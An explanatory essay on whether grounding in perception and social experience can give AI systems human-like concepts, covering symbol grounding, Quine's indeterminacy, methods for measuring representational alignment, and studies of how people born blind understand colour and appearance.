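# Whether grounding in perception and social experience is enough to give AI systems human-like concepts

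## The claim that shared experience gives shared concepts

People and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use the same words, but philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether both attach the same concepts to them. A concept is a mental representation of a kind, property or thing, such as DOG or RED, that a thinker can combine with others. The usual explanation is that people share concepts because they share bodies, senses, communities and languages. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the word "apple". One speaker may immediately think of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, tart one, yet they understand each other. On this account, each can trust the other's use of the word because similar sensorimotor, socio-cultural and linguistic experience underlies how both use it.

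Rane and colleagues think that people and AI systems need common concepts before anyone can sensibly try to give the systems human values. They compare the problem to sharing juice with a young child who believes that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child has no concept of volume yet, so child and adult will struggle to agree on a fair share, whatever they think about fairness.

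Put as a series of steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Two people's private associations with a word differ, but they overlap enough for the two to communicate.
2. The overlap exists because both people have perceived and handled similar things, lived in similar cultures and learned the word among similar other words.
3. Fluent use of a word is not good evidence of such an overlap, because words alone leave open what the speaker means by them.
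4. AI systems lack much of the experience that produces the overlap in people.
5. So nobody can yet assume that a machine means by "apple" what a person means. To earn that assumption, a machine would need words connected with sight and other senses, and it would need to adjust its meanings in exchange with people.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that similar experience produces the overlap in people's concepts. The claim is plausible, but evidence from humans cannot clearly establish it, because people who share experience also share a kind of brain, along with any tendencies it has in how it categorizes things and directs attention. A machine might have similar experience without that kind of brain, and how much its concepts would overlap with ours is an open question.

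Rane and colleagues qualify their argument. They call language a vital but not sufficient part of concept alignment and treat adding vision as a first step, listing hearing, smell, touch and balance among the other relevant senses. They also concede that grounding is often insufficient among people, since two speakers with plenty of shared experience may still have different notions of LOVE or DEMOCRACY. Shared grounding then gives them a starting point for discussion. People adjust meanings in conversation all the time. A listener who pictured a red apple may learn that the speaker meant a green one, and a listener from a region without apples can say so.

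The paper proposes a human standard for machines, with room for variation. In its hypothetical example, research finds that most adults picture a red, sweet apple, that many also think of a Granny Smith, and that children recognise apples by sight well before they use the word reliably. Engineers could use such findings to learn what one person can reasonably expect of another, and could then expect the same of a machine.

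A text-only model is a large language model that learns from text, without images, sound or action. It represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learns to predict the next piece. A vision-language model learns from both images and text. In one common method, it learns to tell matching pairs of images and captions from mismatched ones, so a photograph of an apple and the word "apple" get similar embeddings.

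### The symbol grounding problem

The worry about text-only models predates them. In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, how the symbols in a computer could have meanings of their own. He had in mind programs that manipulate symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. We can interpret the output as being about horses, just as we can interpret the marks in a book, but Harnad called such an interpretation "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads.

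Harnad offered a thought experiment in two versions. In the first, you have to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of unfamiliar characters you look up leads only to more of them. This is very hard, although people who decipher ancient scripts manage something close to it by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. In the second, you have to learn Chinese as your *first* language from the same dictionary. He thought this was impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces a task of this second kind.

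Harnad's remedy was to connect a basic stock of words with the senses. An "iconic" representation is an internal analogue of what an object projects onto the sense organs, and it lets a creature tell one horse from another. A "categorical" representation keeps only the features of that projection that reliably distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and other similar things. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn to pick out these features. On his view, people don't need to perceive every kind of thing they have a word for, because they can learn new words through descriptions that use words already connected with the senses. Somebody who has never seen a zebra, but knows that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could in principle recognize one on first meeting. Harnad didn't think perception was enough, however, because a system that reliably produces "horse" in front of horses has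 only a label until it can combine that label with others into statements.

Harnad's target was rule-governed symbols, whereas modern language models compute with lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this change makes no obvious difference to the puzzle, since a model that relates numbers to other numbers seems as cut off from the world as one that relates symbols to symbols. They go on to argue that some models can overcome the problem. Unlike Harnad's symbols, these numbers are not arbitrary. Training adjusts them according to which words appear together, and most of the text was written by people with experience of horses and other things the words describe.

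How much that helps is disputed. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that language models get around the symbol grounding problem, without solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. In their formal diagram, an arrow for direct experience connects people to the world, but the language model has no such arrow. Its route runs from a person's prompt to an output, and then to the proposition that a person reads into the output. The diagram clearly describes how the model depends on people, but it assumes from the start that readers assign the meaning, so it cannot by itself prove that the model's states have none. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) presents the opposite view as a possibility worth taking seriously. On this view, patterns among words are related to patterns among the things people write about,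 and grounding requires only the right patterns, caused in the right way. The paper does not work this out in detail, and most of the difficulty lies in explaining what counts as the right way.

### Kinds of grounding

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding". In its broadest sense, it covers anything that connects a word or an internal state to something other than words, but writers also use it for connections among words. Four kinds of grounding matter for the question of shared concepts.

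| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word, concept or internal state with | The case of "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Perception and bodily action | The look of the skin, the bite, the taste |
| Social | Other people's usage, through joint attention, correction, convention and culture | A parent names the fruit that both are looking at, and corrects the child who calls a pear an apple |
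| Linguistic | Other words, through the patterns in which they occur together | "Orchard", "core", "pie" |
| Referential | The thing in the world that it is about | Apples |

Coelho Mollo and Millière classify grounding slightly differently. They call linguistic grounding "relational" grounding. Their "communicative" grounding covers one part of social grounding, how speakers in conversation make sure they have understood each other. They add "epistemic" grounding, which links language to a store of information such as a medical database.

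Their main claim is that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. They take sensorimotor grounding to be a link between the representation of a word and sensory representations *in the same system*. This link may explain much about how a mind works, but it only connects one representation to another, and how the sensory representation connects to the world still has to be explained. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them on this point but believes that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

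Harnad said that the connection between a sensory representation and its object is purely causal: horses reflect light, the light reaches the eye, and a history of dealings with horses changes what goes on inside the perceiver. In the same passage, though, he compared the sensory icon to the image in a camera, which does not mean anything until someone interprets it. If the causal history is what connects a representation to its object, then the senses are one way of having such a history, and there might be others. The question of referential grounding in trained models is whether training on text could supply one, and how closely a system's sensory experience resembles ours does not settle it.

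### What grounding might be enough for

A fruit grower knows about apple rootstocks, scab and picking dates, while a five-year-old knows that apples are crunchy and turn up in lunch boxes. They have different *conceptions* of apples, meaning the beliefs, images and examples that each connects with the concept. They can still share the *concept* APPLE, and its *reference*, the things in the world that it is about, is the same fruit for both. If the child thinks that apples grow underground, she is wrong about apples, which is possible only if her concept refers to them.

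This makes the example of DEMOCRACY harder to interpret than it looks. Two citizens who argue about whether a country is a democracy may share one concept but have different conceptions of it, or they may use one word for two concepts. Rane and colleagues write of "aligned notions" without saying which they mean. A study that records what people or machines associate with a word measures something about their conceptions, and any conclusion about their concepts needs a further argument.

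"Is grounding enough for human-like concepts?" is therefore at least three questions.

One question is whether the system sorts things as we do, treating apples as more like pears than like cricket balls, and draws similar inferences about them. This is a matter of degree, and experiments can provide direct evidence about it.

Another question is whether the system's APPLE refers to apples. The case of the child shows that a thinker can refer to the right things with a rather poor conception of them. Conversely, a system's web of similarities for fruit might closely match ours even though nothing makes its states about fruit.

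The last question is whether the system's states have any intentional content, meaning that they are *about* something and can be correct or mistaken about it. A state could have content without referring to apples. For example, a state of a text-only model might be about the word "apple" and the words that tend to follow it, rather than the fruit. But a state with no content cannot refer to apples, so anyone who denies that models have content must also deny that their states refer to anything.

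In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) ask anyone who claims that a system's symbols are grounded to first declare whether their standard is reference to objects, patterns of inference, or social practice. A system may pass on reference to objects but fail on inference or social practice. In one of their examples, an agent in a simple grid world interprets each single word accurately but fails on a new combination of words. This is a toy case, but it is useful because the ability to combine is part of what makes a representation a concept.

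Rane and colleagues say they want communication with machines that is functionally equivalent to communication among people. Having concepts organised like ours, together with some skill at repairing misunderstandings, might be enough for that. But they also describe the goal as shared meaning, which sounds like a claim about reference as well. Evidence that human and machine concepts are organised similarly is not automatically evidence that they refer to the same things.

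Whether sensorimotor grounding is enough for a concept is also a separate question from whether it is necessary. If it is enough, any system that has the grounding has the concept. If it is necessary, no system without the grounding has the concept. The observation in the "apple" argument, that people have both the grounding and the concept, is compatible with either claim, both or neither. A text-only model with human-like concepts would show that sensory input is not necessary, but not whether it is enough. A vision-language model that still categorizes things very differently from people would count against the claim that pictures and captions are enough, but would leave open whether sight is necessary.

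### Pointing at a rabbit

To support doubts about whether the same words carry the same meanings, Rane and colleagues borrow a case that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine published in 1960. A linguist is trying to translate a language unknown to outsiders. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. The linguist then tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on many occasions and noting when the speaker agrees. Suppose the tests go perfectly, and the speaker agrees whenever a rabbit is visible and never otherwise.

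The linguist now knows when the sentence is appropriate but does not yet know what the word refers to. It might refer to rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits, or brief temporal stages in the life of a rabbit. Wherever there is a whole rabbit there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so pointing at one means pointing at the others. Asking whether this is the *same* gavagai as the one a moment ago does not settle the matter, even though a rabbit outlasts each of its stages. The linguist has to translate "same" as well, and a translator who prefers stages can translate it as, say, "belongs to the same rabbit as", so every answer still fits the stage translation.

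Rane and colleagues conclude that taking part in a language does not give anyone access to the concepts behind it, and that we should look for a shared conceptual structure. This argument gives some reason not to trust fluent chatbots, but it counts equally against the hope that perception will supply what language does not. The linguist and the speaker stand in the same field, with the same sort of eyes, looking at the same animal, and what the speaker's word refers to is still undetermined.

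The same applies to Harnad's categorical representations. A detector for rabbits and a detector for undetached rabbit parts would respond to exactly the same scenes. Giving a vision-language model a million captioned photographs of rabbits would not help, since each is also a photograph of undetached rabbit parts.

This problem is stranger than the ordinary mistakes that image classifiers make, because no additional picture can distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. Rane and colleagues mention a system that learned to connect the label "wolf" with the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, which shows that images and labels together can yield the wrong category. But more data can fix that kind of mistake. Adding pictures of wolves on grass and of snow without wolves can show that the label refers to the animal rather than the snow.

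Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which scheme for interpreting a language is right, a stronger claim than that we cannot find out which is right. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) describes his argument that several schemes divide up the reference of "rabbit" differently with no significant effect on which sentences come out true. On the reading in *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), to say that a neighbour's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits is only to say that a correct scheme of translation pairs it with one's own word "rabbit". If Quine was right, there is no further fact about reference that holds for people but not for a machine whose words we can translate smoothly into ours.

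Many philosophers would rather look for something else that fixes reference. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this search through the work of Donald Davidson and David Lewis. It includes "reference magnetism", the idea that some things are more natural candidates for reference than others. If something of this sort fixes reference for people, we can ask whether it does so for machines too, and the answer need not depend on whether they have cameras.

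In practice the linguist writes "rabbit", and is surely right to. This choice assumes that the speaker is enough like the linguist to have a short word for whole, lasting animals and none for their temporal stages. The assumption is safe between humans because they share biology and needs, but whether a machine is enough like a human is the question at issue.

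## How the likeness of two sets of concepts is measured

A machine may sort things as people do to a greater or lesser degree, so researchers measure the similarity numerically. They collect people's judgments about many words or pictures, get comparable data from a model, and calculate how well the two agree. Most of the human judgments come from a few large public collections, and what a study can find depends a good deal on which one it uses.

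### Ratings and lists of features

Rating norms are people's average answers to questions about single words. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on nine scales, and about 33 people rated each word (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*). One scale runs from "very unarousing" (1) to "very arousing" (9). Others cover valence (how good or bad the thing named seems), how concrete it is, how easily people can imagine it and how big it is.

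For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) recruited 3,500 English speakers online to rate 39,707 words and short phrases. Raters scored how much they experience each concept through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (the sense of what is going on inside one's own body), from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly). In separate sessions, they used the same scale to rate how much they experience it through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, torso and the head excluding the mouth. Every list began with the same few words to show raters how to use the scale, such as "account", weak in every sense, and "echo", strong in only one. Each word or phrase has eleven average ratings, six for the senses and five for actions.

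To compare a model with these norms, researchers ask it the same questions and correlate its ratings with the human ones, one scale at a time. They can also treat a word's ratings as coordinates and calculate the distance between two words, as *Sensorimotor distance* does for about 800 million pairs. A separate scale for each sense is useful because people who rate a word's overall concreteness may give sight too much weight and smell too little, as *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* points out.

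The weakness of rating norms is that researchers choose the scales, so the ratings miss any difference for which there is no scale. Xu and colleagues give the example of "pasta" and "roses", which might both get high ratings for smell. Ratings for taste and sight show that pasta is closer to noodles than to roses.

With feature norms, the raters supply the properties themselves. McRae and colleagues built the best-known set by asking hundreds of people to name properties of 541 objects, as described in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019). For "hammer", people might write "is a tool", "is used to hammer nails" and "heavy". Their answers produced 2,526 distinct features, and a later set by Devereux and colleagues has 5,929 features for 638 objects. Two objects count as similar if their lists overlap, so a hammer is more similar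 to a saw than to a pear.

People leave a lot out when they list a concept's features. They rarely mention what most objects have in common, and without a particular situation in mind, few would write that you can throw a tomato. So if a model lists a property that people didn't, that is poor evidence that their concepts differ. A feature is also either on a list or off it, so the only sign of degree is how many people mentioned it.

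### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees photographs of three objects and clicks on the one least like the other two. Most of these studies use the *THINGS* database (Hebart, Dickter and colleagues, 2019), which contains 26,107 photographs of 1,854 concepts of concrete objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) adds 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people. The photographs had no labels, and nobody told the participants what should make an object the odd one out.

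The third object gives context for comparing the other two. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, people might pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, but milk with wine when wine replaces the table. If the tomato appears with lipstick and a rock, it could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because you can throw both.

The simplest way to measure how similar two objects are is to take all the trials that include both and calculate the share in which people chose the third object as the odd one out. *From photos to sketches* uses this measure for smaller sets of pictures. But 1,854 objects make more than a billion possible triplets, and 4.7 million choices cover less than half a percent of them. So researchers fit an embedding to the choices people made and use it to predict what they would choose for the other triplets.

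Zheng and colleagues do this as follows. Each object gets a list of numbers, none below zero, which start out random. The similarity $s$ of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For apple, pear and hammer, the predicted probability that people pair the apple with the pear, and so pick the hammer as the odd one, is

$$P = \frac{e^{s(\text{apple, pear})}}{e^{s(\text{apple, pear})}+e^{s(\text{apple, hammer})}+e^{s(\text{pear, hammer})}}$$

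Suppose apple and pear both have the list (1.5, 0) and hammer has (0, 2). The similarity of apple and pear is 2.25, the other two similarities are 0, and the probability that a person chooses apple and pear as the most similar pair is about 0.83. A program repeatedly adjusts all the numbers to make the choices people made more probable. A penalty on the size of the numbers pushes most of them to zero. With the full data, 66 numbers per object remain, and researchers can usually tell what property each one represents, such as being an animal or being colourful, from the objects that score highest on it.

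Good evidence suggests that the embedding captures more than the choices it was fitted to. Zheng and colleagues took 48 objects and refitted the embedding without any triplet that contained two of them. The similarities it then predicted among the 48 correlated 0.90 with those measured from people's choices. The fitting method doesn't seem to matter much. The method in *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) works from pairwise similarities instead of single choices and predicts new choices almost exactly as well.

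A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Zheng and colleagues also tested lists of numbers that an older method had learned mostly from patterns of words in text. These matched the odd-one-out embedding at predicting which features people list for an object, but they predicted the odd one out only 49% of the time, against 64% for the embedding. The embedding had an advantage on the second test because it was fitted to choices of this kind, but the first result alone would have made the two seem equally human-like.

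### Comparing two sets of similarities

A person's judgments and a model's internal numbers have no common scale, so researchers cannot compare them directly. Representational similarity analysis instead compares the relations between items. The researcher takes the same items for both systems, records how dissimilar each pair is within each system, and correlates the two lists. The table gives invented dissimilarities for four objects.

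| Pair | Person | Model | Person, after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple–pear | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| apple–hammer | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| apple–saw | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| pear–hammer | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| pear–saw | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| hammer–saw | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. Ranked from most to least similar, the pairs in the table come 1st, 4th, 5th, 3rd, 6th and 2nd for the person, and 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 4th, 6th and 1st for the model. Four of the ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. For $n$ pairs and rank differences $d$, the correlation is

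$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.89$$

Much of this apparently close agreement comes from the easy distinction between fruit and tools. A system that made only that distinction, giving 1 to apple–pear and hammer–saw and 10 to every other pair, would still score 0.83 against the person. In a large set of animals, vehicles and foods, a model can likewise score well by separating the broad categories, even if it gets the differences within them wrong.

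If we exchange apple with hammer, and pear with saw, in the person's list, the old value for hammer–saw moves to apple–pear, the old value for pear–hammer moves to apple–saw, and so on, which gives the last column. Every concept now has the wrong name, yet the new list still correlates 0.71 with the original. If we exchange only apple and pear, the person's list correlates with the model's at 0.89, the same as before the exchange. Similar geometry therefore does not show which concept is which. The researcher decided at the start that the model's "apple" should be matched with the person's "apple", and the correlation doesn't test that decision.

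With more items, there is more structure to compare, and fewer wrong pairings fit well. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched the embeddings of image models to those of language models without telling the program which image went with which word. With ten categories, every match was correct in the best cases. A version meant for larger problems sorted a standard set of pictures into ten categories with 51% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. So structure alone can carry a fair amount of information about which item is which, though the amount depends on the items and the models.

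Procrustes alignment compares the embeddings directly. It treats each concept as a point, then shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to bring them as close as possible to their counterparts in the other. Rotation is harmless because a point's direction means nothing by itself. If you train the same model twice from different random starting weights, "cat" will point in different directions, but its relations to other words will be much the same. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the human points that the aligned model points account for, and a perfect fit scores 1. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that this score and representational similarity analysis largely agree across models. Here too, the researcher has to specify in advance which points correspond.

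### How well people agree with each other

People often disagree about the odd one out. If 70% of them pick the hammer in some triplet, the best prediction is "hammer", and it will be wrong 30% of the time. To find the limit this disagreement puts on a model's accuracy, Zheng and colleagues gave many people the same triplets and kept the 614 that had at least 20 usable answers. On average, the most popular answer got 67.3% of the votes, so no model could expect to do better. Their embedding scored 63.7%. Guessing gets 33.3%, so the embedding is about nine-tenths of the way from guessing to the limit.

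Hebart and colleagues found similar ceilings, of about 68%, in the larger collection. They also showed some people the same triplet twice, with at least 16 other trials in between, and put the ceiling for predicting one person's choices at about 86%. The second figure is probably a little high, since people may remember their first answer. Even so, much of the disagreement between people seems to come from stable personal differences rather than carelessness. People's arrangements of concepts share a common core but vary between individuals, so a model has no single human arrangement to match.

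Averaging people's ratings hides those variations, which can make a model look more human-like than it is. Suppose half the variation in each person's ratings reflects a view that everyone shares, and half is personal. Any two people's ratings then correlate 0.5. A model whose ratings are also half shared view and half its own quirks would correlate 0.5 with any one person too. But averaging the ratings of 33 people, about the number who rated each word in the Glasgow Norms, nearly cancels out their quirks, so the model's correlation with that average is about 0.70. Comparing this with the 0.5 between individuals would wrongly suggest that the model's ratings are more human-like than a person's.

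A fairer test is to correlate one person with the average of the others, or the model with one person at a time. Xu and colleagues correlated the model with individuals as well as with averages, and used the agreement between pairs of people as their benchmark. For the Lancaster scales, this benchmark rests on only 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each part of the body, because few raters had judged enough of the same words.

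This test can still overstate how human-like a model is if its answers are close to the average, since its ratings will then match individuals' ratings better than those match each other. Xu and colleagues found this for all four models they tested on valence, or how pleasant a word is. That is evidence that the models have learned the common view of which words are pleasant, but no actual person's ratings match that view exactly.

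### Asking a model and looking inside it

Researchers can ask a model the same questions as people, or they can read the numbers inside it as it processes a word and calculate similarities from those. Studdiford and colleagues used the first method, asking 77 models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects was more similar to a third, then fitting an embedding to the answers. They reasoned that nobody has a general way to find the part of a model that holds its knowledge of concepts, and that giving people and models the same kind of test is fairer. The tests differed slightly because the people had seen photographs and the models got words.

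Asking a model questions about its concepts also tests whether it can understand the questions and follow instructions. Instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of human-like answers in this study. Scores also correlated 0.68 with a separate test of following instructions. Instruction tuning may reorganise a model's concepts, but some of the improvement may only come from following the test's instructions better, because a model that failed to follow them and answered at random would look the same as one with disorganised concepts.

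When Xu and colleagues asked models how much they experience a word through the senses, the models replied that they had no body. The researchers then asked how much *human beings* experience it that way. They argue, correctly, that a model must still use its internal representations to answer. But a text-only model could rate "flower" highly for smell because its training text describes people smelling flowers, much as someone blind from birth could say that rainbows are visual. The rating shows what the model has learned about human experience, but not whether its internal representation of "flower" is close to those of other things that smell.

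Reading the internal numbers avoids this problem, but researchers must choose which ones to use. A model processes a word in many layers, and the similarities can differ from one layer to the next. According to the research that Studdiford and colleagues review, middle layers often match human perception better than the final ones. A researcher who tries every layer and reports only the best match is more likely to find a close one by chance. The internal numbers may also contain distinctions that never affect the model's output. Outside researchers cannot read the internal numbers of proprietary models such as GPT-4, so they have to rely on the models' answers to questions.

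## What perception and action contribute to human concepts

Researchers can use the measures that compare models with people to compare people whose senses differ. Such comparisons can test a claim that the "apple" argument largely assumes, that seeing and handling things helps give us our concepts of them. A modest version of the claim is that perception adds to what we know and imagine about apples. A much stronger version is that nobody could have the concept APPLE without perception.

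### Thinking as partial re-enactment

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1999) argued that concepts consist of stored pieces of perception. Most cognitive scientists at the time assumed instead that the brain translates perceptions into "amodal" symbols, which belong to no particular sense and resemble what they stand for no more than the word "chair" resembles a chair. Barsalou objected that nobody had explained how the brain makes this translation or found direct evidence that it does. He thought that records of perception could serve the same functions as amodal symbols.

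When you look at a car, neurons in your visual system respond to its shape, colour, position and much else. If you attend to one aspect, such as the shape of a door, your brain stores a record of the activity that represents it and leaves out most of the rest. Barsalou calls this record a perceptual symbol. It is a pattern of neural activity and need not produce a conscious image, so it can omit details that a picture would have to show. For example, some neurons may respond to stripes regardless of their number, so a record of their activity could represent a tiger as striped without specifying how many stripes it has.

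You then walk round the car, look under the bonnet and climb in. Each step adds records, which your brain connects according to where the parts are. Pressing the accelerator adds the movement of your foot, the roar of the engine and perhaps some mild excitement. The next car reminds you of the first, so you attend to the same parts again, and your brain adds the records of its doors and wheels to the earlier ones. After many cars you have what Barsalou calls a simulator, an organised store of records that you can partly reactivate when no car is there. Thinking about a dog would likewise restart some of the neural activity that goes with seeing, hearing and stroking dogs. This re-enactment is always sketchy and varies from one thought to the next, so you may recall a bark one time and the feel of fur another.

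Barsalou thinks simulators must do more than record, because we can combine them to represent new things. Combining a photograph of snow with a photograph of a ball would not produce the concept of a snowball. Abstract concepts are harder for his theory to explain. He proposes that TRUTH picks out the experience of finding that a scene matches what you imagined, as when you imagine a balloon above a cloud, then look outside and see one there. This requires records of our own mental activity, which Barsalou also counts as perception. This broad definition of perception lets the theory cover more concepts but also makes it harder to refute. He admits that showing how such records *could* represent truth does not show that people represent it this way.

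Barsalou explains agreement between people much as the "apple" argument does, except that he also attributes it partly to their similar minds. However, he identifies a concept with a simulator, and says that someone grasps a kind adequately once they can simulate the range of experiences that most people in their culture have of it. Taken literally, this standard is hard to meet for anyone whose senses differ from the majority's, since a person who has never seen anything cannot re-enact the sight of a tiger. A person's simulator also holds whatever they have picked up about tigers, so it seems more like a conception than a concept.

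### Does the activity do the understanding?

If understanding a word re-enacts experience, then reading about an action should engage the brain areas that control it. Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller reported in 2004 that it does. They scanned people silently reading verbs for face, arm or leg actions, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The leg verbs activated parts of the motor system close to, or overlapping with, those active when the same people moved their feet.

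Other evidence comes from how fast people respond. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) describes a task that it also adapts for vision-language models. A person reads "He hammered the nail into the wall", then sees a picture of a nail and says whether the sentence mentioned it. The sentence implies that the nail is horizontal, whereas a nail hammered into the floor would be vertical. If people respond faster or more accurately when the picture matches the implied orientation, they have probably inferred that orientation without being asked to. Researchers have reported similar effects for shape, colour, distance and loudness.

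One well-known result of this type, the action-sentence compatibility effect, failed to replicate. In studies of this effect, people judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from their body. They seemed to answer faster when the movement matched the sentence, for instance a movement towards the body for a sentence about someone handing them a pen. Morey and colleagues (2022) coordinated a preregistered replication in 18 laboratories, none of which found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was practically zero. This weakens the claim that understanding such sentences involves preparing the movement, but it does not cast doubt on the brain scans, which measured something else.

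Mahon and Caramazza raised a different problem with the scans in 2008. A reader might understand "kick" through amodal representations, and activity might then spread from these to the leg areas of motor cortex. The motor activity would depend on the word's meaning, but it would be a by-product of understanding. Similarly, talk of lemons can make your mouth water, but we don't conclude from this that saliva is part of the concept LEMON. The nail task can be interpreted the same way. As Jones and colleagues explain, the reader may form an amodal representation of a horizontal nail, which may speed up the response to the matching picture. Since both accounts predict the effect, finding more effects like it will not show which is right.

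A better test would remove the sensory contribution and see whether the concept survives. In patients Barsalou cites, damage to visual areas of the brain tends to disrupt thinking about birds and other things we know mainly by sight, while damage to motor and touch areas tends to disrupt thinking about tools. This is stronger evidence than activity on a scan, because the damage impairs the thinking itself. But an injury can destroy several kinds of knowledge at once if they lie close together in the brain, so the impairment may not come from losing visual records. People blind from birth provide a cleaner test, because they have no visual records to re-enact and have learned their language among sighted people.

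### What people born blind know about appearance

Research shows that blind people can understand more about colour than the philosopher John Locke thought possible. Locke believed that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone who had learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean their texture. But Landau and Gleitman found that Kelli, a blind four-year-old, knew that colours belong to physical things and that only the eyes can perceive them. Blind adults know that orange is closer to red than to blue, and that staring is longer and more intense than peeking.

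Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how much blind people know about what animals look like. They gave 20 adults who were blind from birth, and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, cards with the names of 30 animals in Braille or print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture and by colour. The researchers measured how similar each group considered two animals by how often its members put them in the same pile, then correlated these similarities across the groups. They also calculated how easily sighted people could put each property into words, using an index that is higher when people describe their piles briefly and use the same words.

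| Property | Ease of describing it (sighted people) | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The blind and sighted groups agree well about shape and texture, although averaging makes the agreement look closer than it is for individuals. The difference between a typical blind person and a typical sighted person could be due to chance for shape, but not for texture. No blind participant's colour sorting matched the sighted group's. Blind participants also hardly agreed with each other about colour (0.18), so they had not settled on an alternative set of animal colours.

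Averages also hid individual differences in judgments of size. As groups, blind and sighted participants put 13 animals in nearly the same order. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants bigger than rhinos. But only sighted people consistently ranked bears above cows, and individual blind people matched the usual order much less often than sighted people.

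Kim and colleagues reasoned that if blind people learn what animals look like mainly from sighted people's descriptions, the two groups should agree most about the features that are easiest to describe. They found the reverse. When sighted people sort animals by colour, they label each pile in a word or two, such as "black and white" for pandas and zebras, yet the groups differ most about colour. They agree most about shape, which is the hardest of the three features to describe.

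The alternative explanation is that blind people infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives, for example that robins have wings and feathers because they are birds. The mistakes people make are good evidence for this. Between 30% and 50% of blind participants said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, which is a reasonable inference from knowing that they are mammals and that most mammals have fur. A sighted person is unlikely to have told them so. More than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as you would expect of a fish, while three-quarters of sighted people said skin. Scales was the better answer, since sharks do have tiny scales that are hard to see. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of sighted people picked the parrot, while 63% of blind people picked the giraffe, the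 only one that isn't a bird.

Inference also explains the poor agreement about colour. Polar bears, swans and sheep are all white, so knowing what kind of animal something is says little about its colour. The case against learning from descriptions is weaker than the case for inference. People may seldom mention an animal's colour even if it is easy to describe, though Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that they talk about it less. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, replied that sighted people's language gives little help with the typical colours of animals. If that is right, the colour results don't show that blind people make little use of descriptions, because they may have heard few useful ones. Even so, the belief that elephants are furry still looks like an inference.

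Kim and colleagues could not rule out a further explanation, from Locke, that touch helps blind people learn about shape but they have no similar help with colour. A blind person who hears that a statue is round can connect "round" with things they have held, but can connect "white" only with other words. This explanation is hard to reconcile with how much blind people do know about colour, unless facts about the colours of particular things are harder to remember without an experience to connect them with.

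### Knowing a colour and using it

Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007), in *Effect of congenital blindness on the semantic representation of some everyday concepts*, asked whether colour affects how people group things when nobody mentions it. Participants picked the odd one out among names of fruits and vegetables and among names of household items. Colour influenced sighted people's choices about fruits and vegetables but not blind people's, even when the analysis included only blind participants who could report the colours well. The groups did not differ in this way for household items, where colour is a poor guide to what a thing is.

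A blind person can know that bananas are yellow without that fact making bananas seem any more like lemons. Blind and sighted people therefore differ in how they organise their concepts, which asking them about facts would not reveal. The difference is small, since in the summary by Kim and colleagues, the two groups' judgments of the similarity of everyday objects correlated above 0.88.

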